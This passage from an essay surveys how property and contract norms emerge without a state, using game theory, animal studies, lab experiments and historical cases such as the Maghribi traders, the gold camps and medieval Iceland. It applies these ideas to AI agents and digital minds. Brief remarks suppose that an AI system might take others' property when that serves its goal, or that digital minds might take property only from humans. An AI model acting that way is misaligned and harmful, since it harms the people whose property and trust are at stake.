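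But the neighbour could reason the same way. He could commit to dumping rubbish for ever, whatever it cost him, unless you paid. Friedman answers that you would not believe him, and the explanation depends on focal points. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the idea of a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an outcome that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to see it as the obvious one. Students asked to meet a stranger in New York, with no time or place arranged, went to the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

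Focal points also matter when people can talk but have no reason to believe each other. Two bank robbers have to divide their loot before the police arrive, and each thinks he did more than half the work. If one insists on 60 per cent, the other will suspect that he would take 58. Insisting on an even split is more believable, because a robber who gives it up has no idea where the bargaining will end. In the quarrel over the fence, paying nothing stands out in the same way. The neighbour who demands five dollars a week could just as easily have asked for four or six, so his claim that he will never accept less than five is hard to believe.

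In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, Friedman applies this to two farmers with no government. If they are about equally strong and a stream runs between their farms, they will probably settle on the stream as the boundary. Suppose one then demands a small tribute and points out that the other would lose less by paying than by fighting. The other can believably refuse, because paying would also give up the only boundary they both recognise, and he would then have no natural place to stop the next demand.

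This does not explain every refusal. An extortionist might be able to keep the payment secret and limit his demands, and then paying would be cheaper than refusing, even in the long run. Friedman borrows a further argument from the economist Robert Frank. Ideally, you would look stubborn but give in when challenged. However, people are not very good at hiding what they are like, so you may do better by actually being stubborn, even though this sometimes leads to a fight that was not worth having.

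Simulations in *Punish the thief* support the idea that intruders must be able to see a defender's resolve. Over 20,000 generations, when intruders could not tell how aggressive an owner was, ownership evolved only if fighters lost very little by fighting. When intruders could respond to an owner's aggressiveness, owners defended their property even if fighters lost much more, and theft became rare.

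Friedman uses the same reasoning to explain why Britain sent a fleet to the Falkland Islands after Argentina invaded them in 1982. Moving the few inhabitants to England and supporting them for life would have been far cheaper. But other countries could recognise "defend our boundaries" as a line, which they could not do if it made an exception for the Falklands.

### How a contract moves the line

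A contract creates a new focal point. Before Friedman's axeman agreed to fell the tree, a demand for apples would have been an attempt to move the orchard's owner off the line they had agreed on. Once he has felled it, the same demand is an attempt to restore a line that the owner accepted.

Economists more often explain such behaviour by reputation. The orchard's owner pays so that others will trust him, and the axeman carries out his threat so that others will not cheat him. Friedman thinks this is incomplete, because an axeman could just as easily build a reputation for extortion and skip the work of felling the tree. He also points out that "always enforce" is logically no more consistent than "back down the first, third and fifth time, and fight the second and fourth". People see the former as a policy and the latter as a muddle because of how they classify actions.

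When the shipping company's agent asks for the remaining 400 hours, it is likewise asking the company to return to terms the company accepted. That makes the demand easier to tell apart from extortion, even if the agent has no threat to back it.

Friedman believes that states with police depend on the same kind of expectations, since something must lead police officers to follow the rules too. He would go quietly with an officer who arrested him, even for a crime he had not committed, but would fight one who tried to rob his house. A new law can change what people will fight over just by changing what they regard as an attack. If a court recognises property in water but not in air, a householder will fight a factory that pollutes his stretch of river but put up with one that pollutes his air.

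He suggests that such rules spread outwards from pairs and small groups. Two people who deal honestly with each other gain at once, and others copy them or join them. Rules that help only if nearly everyone obeys can't spread this way. Nineteenth-century whaling captains had norms about who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in, but none that limited the total catch, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction. Digital minds might likewise agree fairly easily on who holds which machine, but fail to agree on a limit to how many copies compete for them.

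### Punishing a wrong done to someone else

In these models, owners mostly defend their own things. Hodgson objects that many writers confuse property with possession, which is only control of a resource. An animal that retreats from an occupied territory respects possession. A woman who goes abroad for a year expects to still own her house when she returns, although she has not been there to guard it. The agent's 400 hours are an even clearer case of property without possession, since they exist only as an entry in the company's accounts. Owners of such things often need other people's help to defend them.

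Everyone would prefer someone else to help, because helping is risky or inconvenient. A passer-by who stops a thief risks getting hurt over a stranger's bicycle, and a customer who boycotts a dishonest shop has to use a worse shop.

Economists have modelled this problem with one seller, two customers and no court. Suppose the seller charges 10 for a job that costs 6 to do properly, and so earns 4 from each customer. It can save 6 by skimping on Anna's job. If only Anna stays away next month, the seller loses 4 and still comes out 2 ahead. If Ben stays away too, the seller loses 8, which is more than it saved by cheating. But Ben was not harmed, and he would have to give up something he wanted to buy.

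Ben may not agree that the seller did anything wrong, because a late delivery that ruins Anna, who keeps no stock, could make no difference to him. If Anna could just declare afterwards that the seller had wronged her, the seller would have no way of knowing in advance what to avoid. The customers need a public way of classifying wrongs, and somebody whose decision they all accept in doubtful cases. Village elders or a merchants' guild could provide this without any police. The seller can then work out beforehand which shortcuts will lead to a boycott.

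Ben knows from the shared classification when to boycott the seller, but he also needs a reason to do it. In the model, if Ben keeps buying, Anna and the seller conclude that he no longer thinks the rules are worth defending. Nobody then expects another joint boycott, so the seller can safely cheat Ben next. Ben therefore gives up one month's purchase to keep his own protection. This is worthwhile only if the rules forbid enough of the things Ben himself would complain about, and if he expects the rules to stay much the same. That would explain why working legal systems tend to have general, stable rules, along with procedures that let people put their own case.

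The model shows that such an arrangement can last, but not that one will arise. The result also depends on Ben being indispensable to the boycott. If the seller had a thousand customers, Ben's custom would hardly matter, and he could leave the boycott to the others. He would then need another reason to join, such as indignation or the threat that others would punish him for shirking.

By the same reasoning, the rules need not protect anyone whose help is not needed. If a third customer buys so little that losing her business would not matter to the seller, the rules can ignore wrongs against her and still keep Anna's and Ben's support. A peasant in a society of nobles might be in the same position. AI agents are in it today if companies can do without their cooperation, and humans would be in it later if digital minds could punish wrongdoers effectively without human help.

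### What the models require of software

This reasoning doesn't require a body or a human brain. Maynard Smith and Parker measured payoffs in offspring, but any quantity that a party tries to increase would work. AI agents could even go through a kind of selection, if customers kept the successful ones and developers copied them. But the models have other requirements that digital minds may not meet.

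Respect for owners without police depends partly on repeated contact. You refuse a neighbour's demand for payment because giving in might invite more demands. Hume thought that rules of justice reach only as far as people's dealings with one another. They begin within a family, then extend to several families that unite, and later to whole societies that trade. An agent that completes one purchase and then shuts down has no later dealings to protect, and one that can open a new account under another name may escape its record. The developer of a million short-lived agents does have a continuing interest, so the restraint that matters may be the developer's.

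The parties also need comparable power to hurt each other. Friedman assumes rough equality when his farmers settle on the stream. A slightly stronger farmer cannot easily extract tribute from the others, but a vastly stronger one has no need to bargain with them, as Hume illustrates with a species of creatures too weak to resist.

Friedman's account begins with what he calls natural property. A person can move their own arm by willing it, while anyone else has to use force or threats, so a person's body is theirs in practice even where there is no law. Friedman also counts a hidden gun as natural property, because only its owner knows where it is. Software on a company's machines lacks the control that a person has over their body, because the operator can stop it with a command. A digital mind would have more natural property if it ran on hardware under its own control, or held data that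 only it could decrypt.

Commitment could work differently for software. An operator who can edit an agent can remove its stubbornness, so the agent's threats may not be credible. But outsiders who could inspect an agent's code might be able to confirm that it would never give in. That would help extortionists as well as honest owners. Friedman's neighbour fails because nobody believes he will insist on exactly five dollars. An agent that could prove it would insist on five dollars would not need a focal point, and the advantage might go to whichever party committed first.

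Finally, the parties have to recognise the same line. In Friedman's example, two people must pick the same number from a list without talking. Most people would choose 100 because it is round, while two mathematicians might choose 2 because it is the only even prime. Each pair can agree because their minds are limited in similar ways. Friedman writes that "to a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique", and such a mind would have no reason to pick one over another. He concludes that violence is especially likely where cultures meet, because the people there classify things differently.

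Uploads would see the boundaries that humans see, at least at first. AI agents that have learned from human writing probably recognise many of them too, but may not treat them as the obvious places to stop. Bertram argues in *Property in the Moral Life of Human Beings* that people's grasp of property seems too deeply embedded in human nature to be merely a product of the state. If he is right, humans bring to these games a grasp of property that the payoffs don't include, and an AI agent would have to acquire it from training. Copies of a single model would find it very easy to coordinate with each other, perhaps on boundaries that humans had not noticed.

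### Too many possible lines

Even parties who think alike may see several obvious ways to decide who owns something. Hume retells an old story about two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought it impossible to decide which colony owned the city, because touching a gate and piercing it with a spear seem about equally good signs of possession.

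Whole systems of ownership differ in this way, and *The continuing evolution of ownership* describes four. Foragers tend to keep the food they find, while hunters of large game share the meat with their group. In hierarchical societies goods pass to people of higher status, and under modern title they go to whoever holds the legal document. The mathematics narrows the choice less than one might hope. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that some contests between unequal parties have a continuum of equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, in sharp contrast to Maynard Smith and Parker's results.

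Friedman's theory is therefore better at explaining why a rule lasts than at predicting which rule people will adopt. This weakens the theory most when it is applied to digital minds, because "respect every claim in the public register, whoever holds it" and "humans can own things and software cannot" are both clear rules. If people already follow the second, the theory implies that they have a reason to keep defending it.

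The same difficulty could hurt humans. Friedman's farmer can refuse to pay tribute because the demands have no natural stopping point. If digital minds took property only from humans, the line between humans and digital minds would be a natural stopping point, so digital owners might not fear that their own property would be taken next.

Lines can last even when they have large exceptions. Friedman sees little moral difference between a tax collector and a thief, yet he pays the tax collector and would fight the thief. He defines a government as an institution against which people have dropped the commitments they keep up against everyone else. Most people who pay taxes do not conclude that their neighbours may also take their property.

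An exception for humans would be harder to define if uploads existed. An upload might remember buying the house that its living relatives still occupy, and the other digital minds would have to decide whether the exception covered that house.

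## Experiments and field studies on ownership in animals and people

According to Maynard Smith and Parker's model, any visible difference can settle a contest, and the loser gives way because the prize isn't worth a fight. Zoologists have tested these claims on butterflies and birds, and economists and psychologists have run related studies on students and small children.

### Butterflies and great tits

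The best-known test began by chance in the summer of 1976, when the zoologist Nick Davies was living in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, and noticed male speckled wood butterflies chasing each other in patches of sunlight. He later described the work to Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. A male would perch in a patch and wait for females. If another male flew in, the two spiralled round each other for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies netted owners and let newcomers take over their patches. When he released the original owners, the newcomers won every time, even if they had been there for only a minute or two.

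The owner rule predicts this result if the owner is whoever holds the patch at the moment. The model also predicts a fight when both animals think they are the owner. About five times, Davies slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing, and when the two met they fought much harder than usual. Theorists took the study as evidence that arriving first could settle a contest the way a coin toss does. The economist Herbert Gintis also relied on the study in a 2007 article on the evolution of private property, which Econlib (2013) summarises.

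Davies's result did not hold up. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, reports that other researchers saw speckled wood owners leave their patches for a while and found that they could retake them from newcomers when they came back. One explanation for Davies's result was body heat, since a butterfly kept in a net may be colder than one in the sun. Davies had tried to rule out harm from the net by releasing some owners onto empty patches. They quickly reoccupied the patches, but had no rival to beat there. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ran experiments on two populations of the species and rejected both body heat and an arbitrary coin-toss rule as explanations. They concluded that more aggressive males end up holding patches, and that each win makes a male more likely to win again.

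Motivation also affects who wins. A Bug Blog (2011) summarises an experiment in which time in a sunspot made a male persist longer in a fight, so he could win even if he started as the weaker one. According to *Game theory in biology*, the important factor was whether he had recently met females near the territory. Males do gain from holding a sunspot. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found that residents in an enclosure with a single sunspot mated about twice as often as other males.

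Takeuchi doubts that these are fights over territory. Butterflies have no weapons, and may not be able to tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. Each male may be chasing the other hoping it is a female, and give up when this starts to look unlikely. Even the marks that researchers paint on the wings can affect the outcome. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* discusses a study in which males with a red dot won more often than males with a green one. Davies had used several colours, and told Sridhar that he should have checked for this.

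Davies now thinks he accepted the coin-toss explanation too quickly. He suspects that the intruders he studied left because sunspots were plentiful and another would soon be free. On this explanation, a long fight still wasn't worthwhile, but the reason was the supply of sunspots.

Great tits behave more as Davies had originally expected his butterflies to. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed resident pairs, waited until other pairs had moved in, and then released the residents. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win, so chance alone did not decide the contests. Davies's explanation is that birds fight harder for a territory once they have got to know it.

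Across species, owners usually win. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, cite a survey of 100 papers in which 84 species followed the owner rule and only one followed its opposite. But Kokko, Lopez-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), who conducted the survey, considered the evidence inconclusive on whether owners win merely because they are owners. Many experiments record who won but not how much each animal wanted to fight. Field studies therefore support the owner rule well, but give little support to the idea that an arbitrary difference is enough to sustain it.

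### Does any visible difference work for people?

Fabbri and his co-authors tested this question in an experiment with 474 people in Rome, most of them students. Participants played a hawk-dove game for 30 rounds in groups of six, with new partners drawn at random each round. In each round, paired players competed for 50 tokens, and if both chose hawk, they lost 25 each. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession".

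The experimenters varied what set the two players apart before each contest:

- In one version the computer gave the tokens to one player at random.
- In two others the players competed for them, either by moving sliders on a screen or by hunting for a hidden code.
- In a fourth version nobody held the tokens, and the computer labelled one player red and the other blue at random.
- In the last, nobody held the tokens either, but the players competed for the colour in the code hunt.

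Only one of the 15 groups with random colours settled on a clear rule, though the payoffs were the same in every version. If people only needed a visible difference, "red fights and blue yields" should have worked as well as "the holder fights and the other yields". In the other versions, players tended to let the holder, or the winner of the code hunt, keep the tokens, and possession never led to the opposite rule, in which the holder yields. Holders defended the tokens most often when they had won them in the slider task, which the experimenters meant to represent Locke's labour.

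Thirty rounds may be too few for a colour rule to develop. But the participants didn't need that time to work out a rule about possession or effort, which suggests that they brought one with them. The design cannot show where they got it. As Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, university students have had years of exposure to property, but none to a rule of yielding to people with red labels.

### When taking is free

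Other experiments let participants discover that they could take things. In DeScioli and Wilson's *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, players in a virtual world foraged for food, which they could exchange for cash, and could fight one another over it. When the food lay in clusters, the player who reached a cluster first was more likely to win a fight over it. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and first arrivals had no such advantage. This fits the theory, because a rule about who yields is useful only where people would otherwise fight. The result also resembles Demsetz's account of the beaver hunters.

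In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), participants could specialise and trade, but they could also take each other's goods at no cost. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023), by a co-author of related experiments, quotes instructions that promised cash for the red and blue items in a player's "house", however they got there. Only some groups came to respect one another's goods. These groups organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. In some sessions the experimenters also offered private means of protecting goods, but on average these made matters worse.

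Wilson later ran a live demonstration for an audience, and Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) includes photographs of people laughing as they robbed each other. He explained that they were amazed at how precarious respect for property was.

Experience may help or hinder peaceful exchange. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), players had plenty at different times, and both sides lost something when a player resisted a theft. Many tried to take at first but shifted over time to giving and receiving in turn, which the instructions had not suggested. *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson) found that groups with a history of unenforced property rights were later worse at building long-distance trade.

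*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* compared people with computer programs that returned favours and shifted towards whatever behaviour had earned more. The experimenters tuned the programs to match people in a market with protected property, then used them to predict what people would do once theft was possible. The predictions failed because participants in five of six sessions invented "mutual taking", in which each let the other take goods in exchange. The programs adopted this arrangement when the experimenters made it available, and they then matched human behaviour again. These programs, which were far simpler than current AI agents, did not invent the convention themselves, but self-interested adjustment was enough to sustain it once they had it.

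### Hunting circles on a screen

Bart Wilson also recreated the problem of the nineteenth-century whalers in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012). In the experiment, 144 undergraduates chased white circles around a screen and threw "lines" at them. In the first version, a circle was worth a dollar, but if two players pulled in the same one, each got 25 cents and the rest was lost. A second player who joined in could therefore gain 25 cents, minus ten cents for the line, while reducing the first player's earnings by 75 cents. This meant players could profit from breaking the rule, unlike Hume's rowers.

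The experimenters first tested 12 randomly formed groups of six. Half the groups hunted slow circles that were easy to land, like right whales, and half hunted fast ones, like sperm whales. Only three groups, all hunting slow circles, established an effective rule. They agreed in the chat room that whoever had a line attached to a circle should be left to land it. By the last six rounds, their members threw fewer than two wasteful lines a round, compared with eight in the other three groups that hunted slow circles.

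In the second half of the study, the experimenters watched players hunt in pairs, then put the pairs that had interfered least into "civil" groups and the others into "rude" ones, without telling the players. Talking was not enough to stop theft in one rude group, which agreed that everyone would earn more if nobody stole but carried on stealing. Over six rounds, the civil groups threw an average of 9.3 wasteful lines, against 29.3 in the rude groups. With only six groups of each kind, this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It does suggest that some people are more willing than others to leave a neighbour's catch alone, though players might also have learned restraint from a considerate first partner.

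Even well-meaning players disagreed about what counted as stealing. In one civil group, a player called Green paid extra to mark a circle with her colour, but it got away and another player, Teal, caught it. Green asked for half, and Teal refused because Green had lost it. Each was following a rule that real whalers had used. When the experimenters replaced the slow circles with fast ones, waste rose again in several civil groups because the old rule no longer suited the prey.

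### Who had it first

Small children have little to gain by siding with an owner in a story, so their judgements help test whether people respect ownership only when it benefits them. The psychologists Ori Friedman and Karen Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, proposed that people assume the first person to possess an object is its owner, even if somebody else has it later. Children who see two characters use a toy in turn tend to say that the first user owns it. They assign the toy to someone who no longer holds it, which goes beyond what the butterflies do. In Hodgson's terms, the children are judging property as well as possession.

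Young children's assumption that the first possessor owns an object can mislead them when the object changes hands. Three- and four-year-olds in Friedman and Neary's experiments were unsure whether a toy given as a present belonged to the giver or the recipient, unless it came in a wrapped box. Blake and Harris (2009) found that four-year-olds could distinguish a gift, which changes the owner, from a theft, which does not. Noles and Keil tested a wider range of transfers and found that seven- and eight-year-olds were biased towards first possessors, but older children were not.

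In *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues argue that because ownership is invisible, children infer it from an object's history. Early possession is one clue to ownership, and children do not apply "first come, first served" as a fixed rule. The first experiment involved 85 children aged three to five. In *First Possession Beyond the Law*, Friedman and Neary note that property law also favours earlier possessors over later ones, and suggest that adults and children reason in much the same way.

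Fabbri and colleagues take such studies as a sign that respect for property is partly innate. This goes further than the evidence, because a three-year-old has already heard "that's not yours" many times, and most of the research has involved middle-class Western preschoolers. But the studies show that people recognise the same boundaries between what belongs to them and what belongs to others from an early age, as David Friedman's theory of focal points requires.

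### What bystanders pay to punish

In one of the three successful groups in the circle hunt, a player called Green kept taking other people's catches. The others agreed to steal only from Green, and Green eventually stopped. They defended their property as a group without any authority, but they could earn up to 25 cents from each circle they spoiled, so the episode does not show that people will defend someone else's claim at a loss to themselves.

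Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether bystanders punish unfair sharing in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004). One player received 100 points and could give some to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and no stake in the outcome, but could give up a point to take three away from the first player. Although a purely self-interested bystander would have kept all 50 points, almost two thirds punished players who gave away less than half, and they punished more severely the less the player had given.

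Ben joined the boycott on Anna's behalf only to keep his own protection, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders paid to punish others with no protection to gain. Their willingness to do so helps explain how people might enforce claims even in a market of a thousand customers. But the bystanders were punishing stinginess. The first player had taken nothing from anyone, and some would say the bystanders were penalising an owner for keeping what was his. People's readiness to punish could therefore threaten property they think unfair as well as protect property they think fair.

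### Calculation and disposition

A person may leave someone else's bicycle alone because taking it would lead to a fight, a boycott or a bad reputation. This is calculated respect, and it lasts only as long as the person expects to lose more than they gain by taking the bicycle. Dispositional respect is an inclination to leave the bicycle alone without weighing the consequences each time, so it can last even when the person would benefit from taking it.

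The experiments contain evidence of both calculation and a disposition to respect property. The foragers who yielded only where food was clustered, and the players who stopped taking once they saw that exchange earned them more, seem to have acted on calculation. Calculation explains less well why players in Rome respected possession but ignored random colours, or why bystanders spent points on strangers. The clearest evidence for a disposition comes from games in which one player may take money from another who cannot respond. Fabbri and colleagues report that potential takers in such games still respect the other player's holdings to some extent.

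Natural selection may have produced the disposition to respect property by favouring ancestors who avoided pointless fights. People would then inherit it without having to work out its benefits themselves. Upbringing could have a similar effect within one lifetime.

For digital minds, whether respect for property is calculated or a disposition matters more than where the disposition came from. Calculated respect should extend to any agent that can foresee consequences, if it faces the same losses and repeated dealings as the people in these experiments. It would disappear if the agent became too strong to resist or too well hidden to catch. An upload would also keep the disposition, whether it came from genes or childhood, because the copied brain would contain the effects of both. The upload might still respect property after it had nothing left to fear, at least until someone edited the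 disposition.

A trained system has neither the evolutionary history nor the childhood. It may pick up human judgements about ownership from its training text, and its developer can reward it for leaving other people's things alone. But a system that can correctly say who owns a toy may still take it when that serves its goal. The studies of children measured only whether they could say who owned a toy.

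## Historical cases of property and contract where the state was weak or absent

People have maintained rules of property and contract for years, with their livelihoods at stake, where courts and police were absent, far away or not worth using. These cases add to the evidence from laboratory games, which participants play for an hour or two, for small sums, in a country that has police.

### A boycott across the Mediterranean

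In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean from their centre in Fustat, now part of Cairo. They could not travel with all their goods, so they relied on agents in distant ports. An agent who received a cargo of flax could lie about the price it fetched, or keep the money. Agents worked in return for favours. According to Harvard Law School's *HLS Private Law Workshop* (2017), a merchant who asked an agent to sell his flax abroad owed the agent a task of equal value, such as introducing him to important merchants.

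The economic historian Avner Greif argues that Maghribi traders kept their agents honest by refusing, as a group, to deal with anyone who had cheated one of them. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) gives the example of Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem. When others accused him of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him. Abūn complained to one former associate that the man was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote in another letter that nobody in those lands would go into business with him.

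The merchants in Sicily had lost nothing, so they were in the same position as Ben, the customer who has to decide whether to boycott a seller who cheated Anna. In Greif's model they have a selfish reason to join in, because an agent with a clean record is cheaper to hire. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 50. If he has a good name, he expects future business worth 80 from various merchants and would lose all of it by stealing, so he stays honest at the usual rate of pay. If everyone else shuns him, he has only one merchant's business to lose, worth perhaps 20, and that merchant would have to pay him much more to keep him honest.

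Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that only some of them belonged to a network of trusted associates. Part of the dispute over Abūn is about whether someone accused him in a court of law, as Greif's critics read the text. Greif replies that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any gathering place, such as a reception hall.

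Greif also checked the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite and found only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to show how often traders went to court. This is fair, because the papers come from the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat, where people left old documents unsystematically. But it doesn't explain away the letters about Abūn. Greif has never denied that the traders used courts. In his view, the courts made cheating public, helped define what counted as cheating and registered agreements, while the fear of losing business did most of the enforcing.

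The group did not have to be small or close-knit for this to work. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the merchants' letters and found that news circulated within each trading centre, while a few strong ties carried the important news between centres. This takes far less effort than keeping every trader informed about every other. Bernstein concludes that the facts Greif's critics raise do not undermine his central idea.

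Gossip also harmed people who had done little or nothing wrong. According to a historian whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network of associates. Another trader, Sumhun ben Da'ud, had asked a correspondent to pay two of his creditors in Fustat, but the correspondent did not. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* quotes Sumhun's complaint that the creditors' letters, "filled with condemnations", had "reached everyone".

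According to Greif, the traders gave up long-distance commerce in the twelfth century for political reasons and then merged into other Jewish communities. Their system of enforcement ended because the trade ended, not because cheats overwhelmed it.

### Neighbours who ignored the law

The ranchers Ellickson studied in Shasta County had a working state but largely ignored its rules about cattle. The law divided the county into open and closed range. On open range, a rancher generally owed nothing if his cattle wandered onto a neighbour's unfenced land. On closed range, he had to pay for the damage even if he had been careful. Ellickson reported in his 1991 book that the difference hardly mattered, though economists would have expected neighbours to bargain from whichever rule applied. People on both kinds of range believed that a good neighbour controls his animals and makes up for any harm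 they do, and many were mistaken about the law.

Nobody had enacted this norm. Neighbours enforced it by keeping a rough mental account of what they owed each other over things such as stray cattle, shared fences and borrowed tools. Someone who found a cow in his alfalfa could let the matter pass, because he would probably need a favour soon. A rancher who fell too far behind first got a reminder, then became the subject of gossip, and after that a neighbour might threaten his animals. A single job, such as cleaning up a shipping company's customs records, would not create such an account, because the two sides would have nothing else to set against the debt.

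The norm failed against one large rancher who didn't mind what people said about him. His cattle kept straying, and in 1973 his opponents persuaded the county's board of supervisors to close the range where the cattle roamed. Otherwise the neighbours' order still held when Ellickson described it, and it may have lasted partly because they could turn to the state when gossip failed.

### Claims in the gold camps

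California's gold miners had much less to do with each other than the ranchers did. Most were strangers who hoped to get rich and leave. A carpenter found gold in January 1848, just before Mexico ceded California to the United States. In February the American military governor, Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican law on mining and put nothing in its place. He could not have enforced a new law, because his soldiers, who earned seven dollars a month, deserted to dig for gold.

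Nearly 10,000 people rushed to the mines that year, almost all carrying guns. Yet Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, quotes Mason, who was surprised to find so little crime. Gold land was plentiful at first, so miners could avoid quarrels by moving on. But by the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and thousands might arrive at ground that four or five men had been working.

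The miners responded by holding meetings to set the boundaries of each district and make its rules by majority vote. At Jackass Gulch, a claim could not exceed 100 feet square, and a jury of five settled disputes. A miner who had enough water to work his claim but stayed away for five days lost it, unless he was ill or had another reasonable excuse. If a miner kept the rules, others would help him drive off intruders. A notice on one claim warned that the district's law was backed up by shotguns.

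In a later article, *Might Makes Rights* (1981), Umbeck argued that nobody would agree to a smaller share than he could have taken by force. Guns made most miners about equally dangerous, so he expected their claims to be roughly equal in value, and so smaller where the ground was richer. A case in his earlier paper shows how this could work without anyone firing a shot. On one river bar, the first arrivals staked out large claims until no ground was left. Newcomers soon outnumbered them and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the first arrivals had to accept it. Force did not settle everything, though, because the first arrivals kept the right to choose their claims first.

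John Sutter, who owned the sawmill where the carpenter found the gold, had even less backing for his claim. He demanded up to half of what miners dug up nearby, although Mason had refused to recognise his right to the land. Miners paid him something for a while. He lowered his demand to a third, then dropped it after a party from Oregon refused to pay.

### How secure the claims were

Historians disagree about whether the miners had secure property at all. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2012) examined 52 mining codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim and 42 required the holder to work it, but only four defined when a claim counted as abandoned. Most claims turned out to be poor, and miners were constantly looking for better ones. They usually got a claim by taking over, or "jumping", one that its holder appeared to have abandoned. The codes were designed at least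 as much to limit holders as to protect them. *Order Without Law?* (Clay and Wright 2004) concluded that this balance produced chronic insecurity and litigation.

The legal historian Andrea McDowell suggests that miners accepted such rules because each could picture himself jumping a claim as easily as defending one. Her *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004) used the camps to test Sugden's theory that people will keep to a rule without the threat of punishment if it spares them damaging confrontations. McDowell found that the system was stable because miners could predict that other holders would defend their claims, and that parties accepted arbitrators' decisions. This pattern is close to the owner rule in Maynard Smith and Parker's model. The two views can both be right, since a miner could be fairly safe while digging and still lose his claim soon after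 he stopped.

Companies that dammed rivers had more to fight over, because one company's dam could flood the claims upstream. In July 1851 companies on the Mokelumne River arranged to elect two arbitrators, with a jury if necessary. Later that month, miners at Mormon Island resolved that a company must pay damages if its dam flooded an older claim. In *Efficiency and/or Fairness*, Kanazawa found little evidence that miners tore down one another's dams.

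This peace covered only the people whom the majority accepted, and the rules gave little to anyone who could neither outvote the majority nor fight it. According to ESCLH Blog's *We the Miners* (2022), the miners expelled foreigners from the diggings and allowed their countrymen to massacre local Native Americans. Guttman (2018), in *Wild West Book Review*, describes a mob of white miners in Mariposa County that ordered Chinese miners out as early as 1849. According to Macmillan's *The American Promise*, Americans also took land from the Spanish and Mexican ranchers, whose titles the federal government had promised to respect.

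The miners' agreement on rules may have mattered a great deal, judging by the squatter wars over farmland elsewhere in the state in the 1850s and 1860s. Clay (2005) studies these wars in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*. Nobody could be sure who owned the land. Contracts could have reduced the damage, and courts would have enforced them, but the parties seldom made any.

The camps' order ended when the state took it over. From 1851 California's courts could decide mining cases by the miners' own customs, and federal laws between 1866 and 1872 largely confirmed those customs. The first of these laws offered miners full legal title, but by 1867 only four claims had completed the process. Umbeck infers that most miners already felt secure enough. It might equally mean that they did not expect to stay on one claim for long.

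### Iceland's saleable claims

Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police, army or king. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* dates this system from the late ninth to the mid-thirteenth century. David Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) describes how it worked. A few dozen chieftains made the laws at a yearly assembly and chose the judges. A chieftaincy was private property, which its holder could sell, lend or leave to an heir. Every farmer had to follow a chieftain but could switch to another, so chieftains had to compete for followers.

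If one man injured or killed another, the victim or his family had to bring the case themselves. The usual penalty, even for killing, was a payment to them. An offender who refused to pay became an outlaw. Anyone could then kill him without owing compensation, and people who sheltered him broke the law.

A poor farmer could hardly carry out such a judgement against a powerful neighbour. Friedman's answer is that the farmer could sell his claim, or even give it away, to someone strong enough to win the case and collect the money. Even if the farmer received very little, the offender still had to pay for attacking him. The shipping company's agent has the same weakness as the farmer. It could sell its claim to the 400 hours to a firm that the company had reason to fear, but only if a court recognised that the agent had a claim to sell.

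Icelanders also used arbitration for disputes that could have led to war. Around the year 1000, when Christians and pagans were close to fighting, both sides agreed to accept the decision of a pagan chieftain with strong ties to the Christians. He ruled that everyone must become Christian. Formulations (1994) presents this as a striking example of respect for arbitration, but also traces the later trouble to it, because a compulsory tithe followed in 1097. Much of the tithe went to church owners, who were often chieftains, and gave them an income that did not depend on pleasing their followers.

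By the early thirteenth century a handful of families controlled most of the chieftaincies, and a farmer who disliked his chieftain had few others to turn to. The families fought one another for decades, until the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king in 1262–64. Friedman calculated that even in the system's last fifty years or so, the yearly rate of violent death was about the same as the murder rate in the United States when he was writing. The system had also lasted more than three centuries. So it was far from a war of all against all, but this does little to explain why it collapsed.

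Iceland's leading families could gather up chieftaincies because chieftaincies could be bought, and the rules seem to have set no effective limit on how many one family could control. People who admire the system tend to blame the tithe, since it was a tax, but the tithe only gave these families money. Gogłoza criticises how modern anarchists use Iceland as a model, and how the system ended is a good reason for caution.

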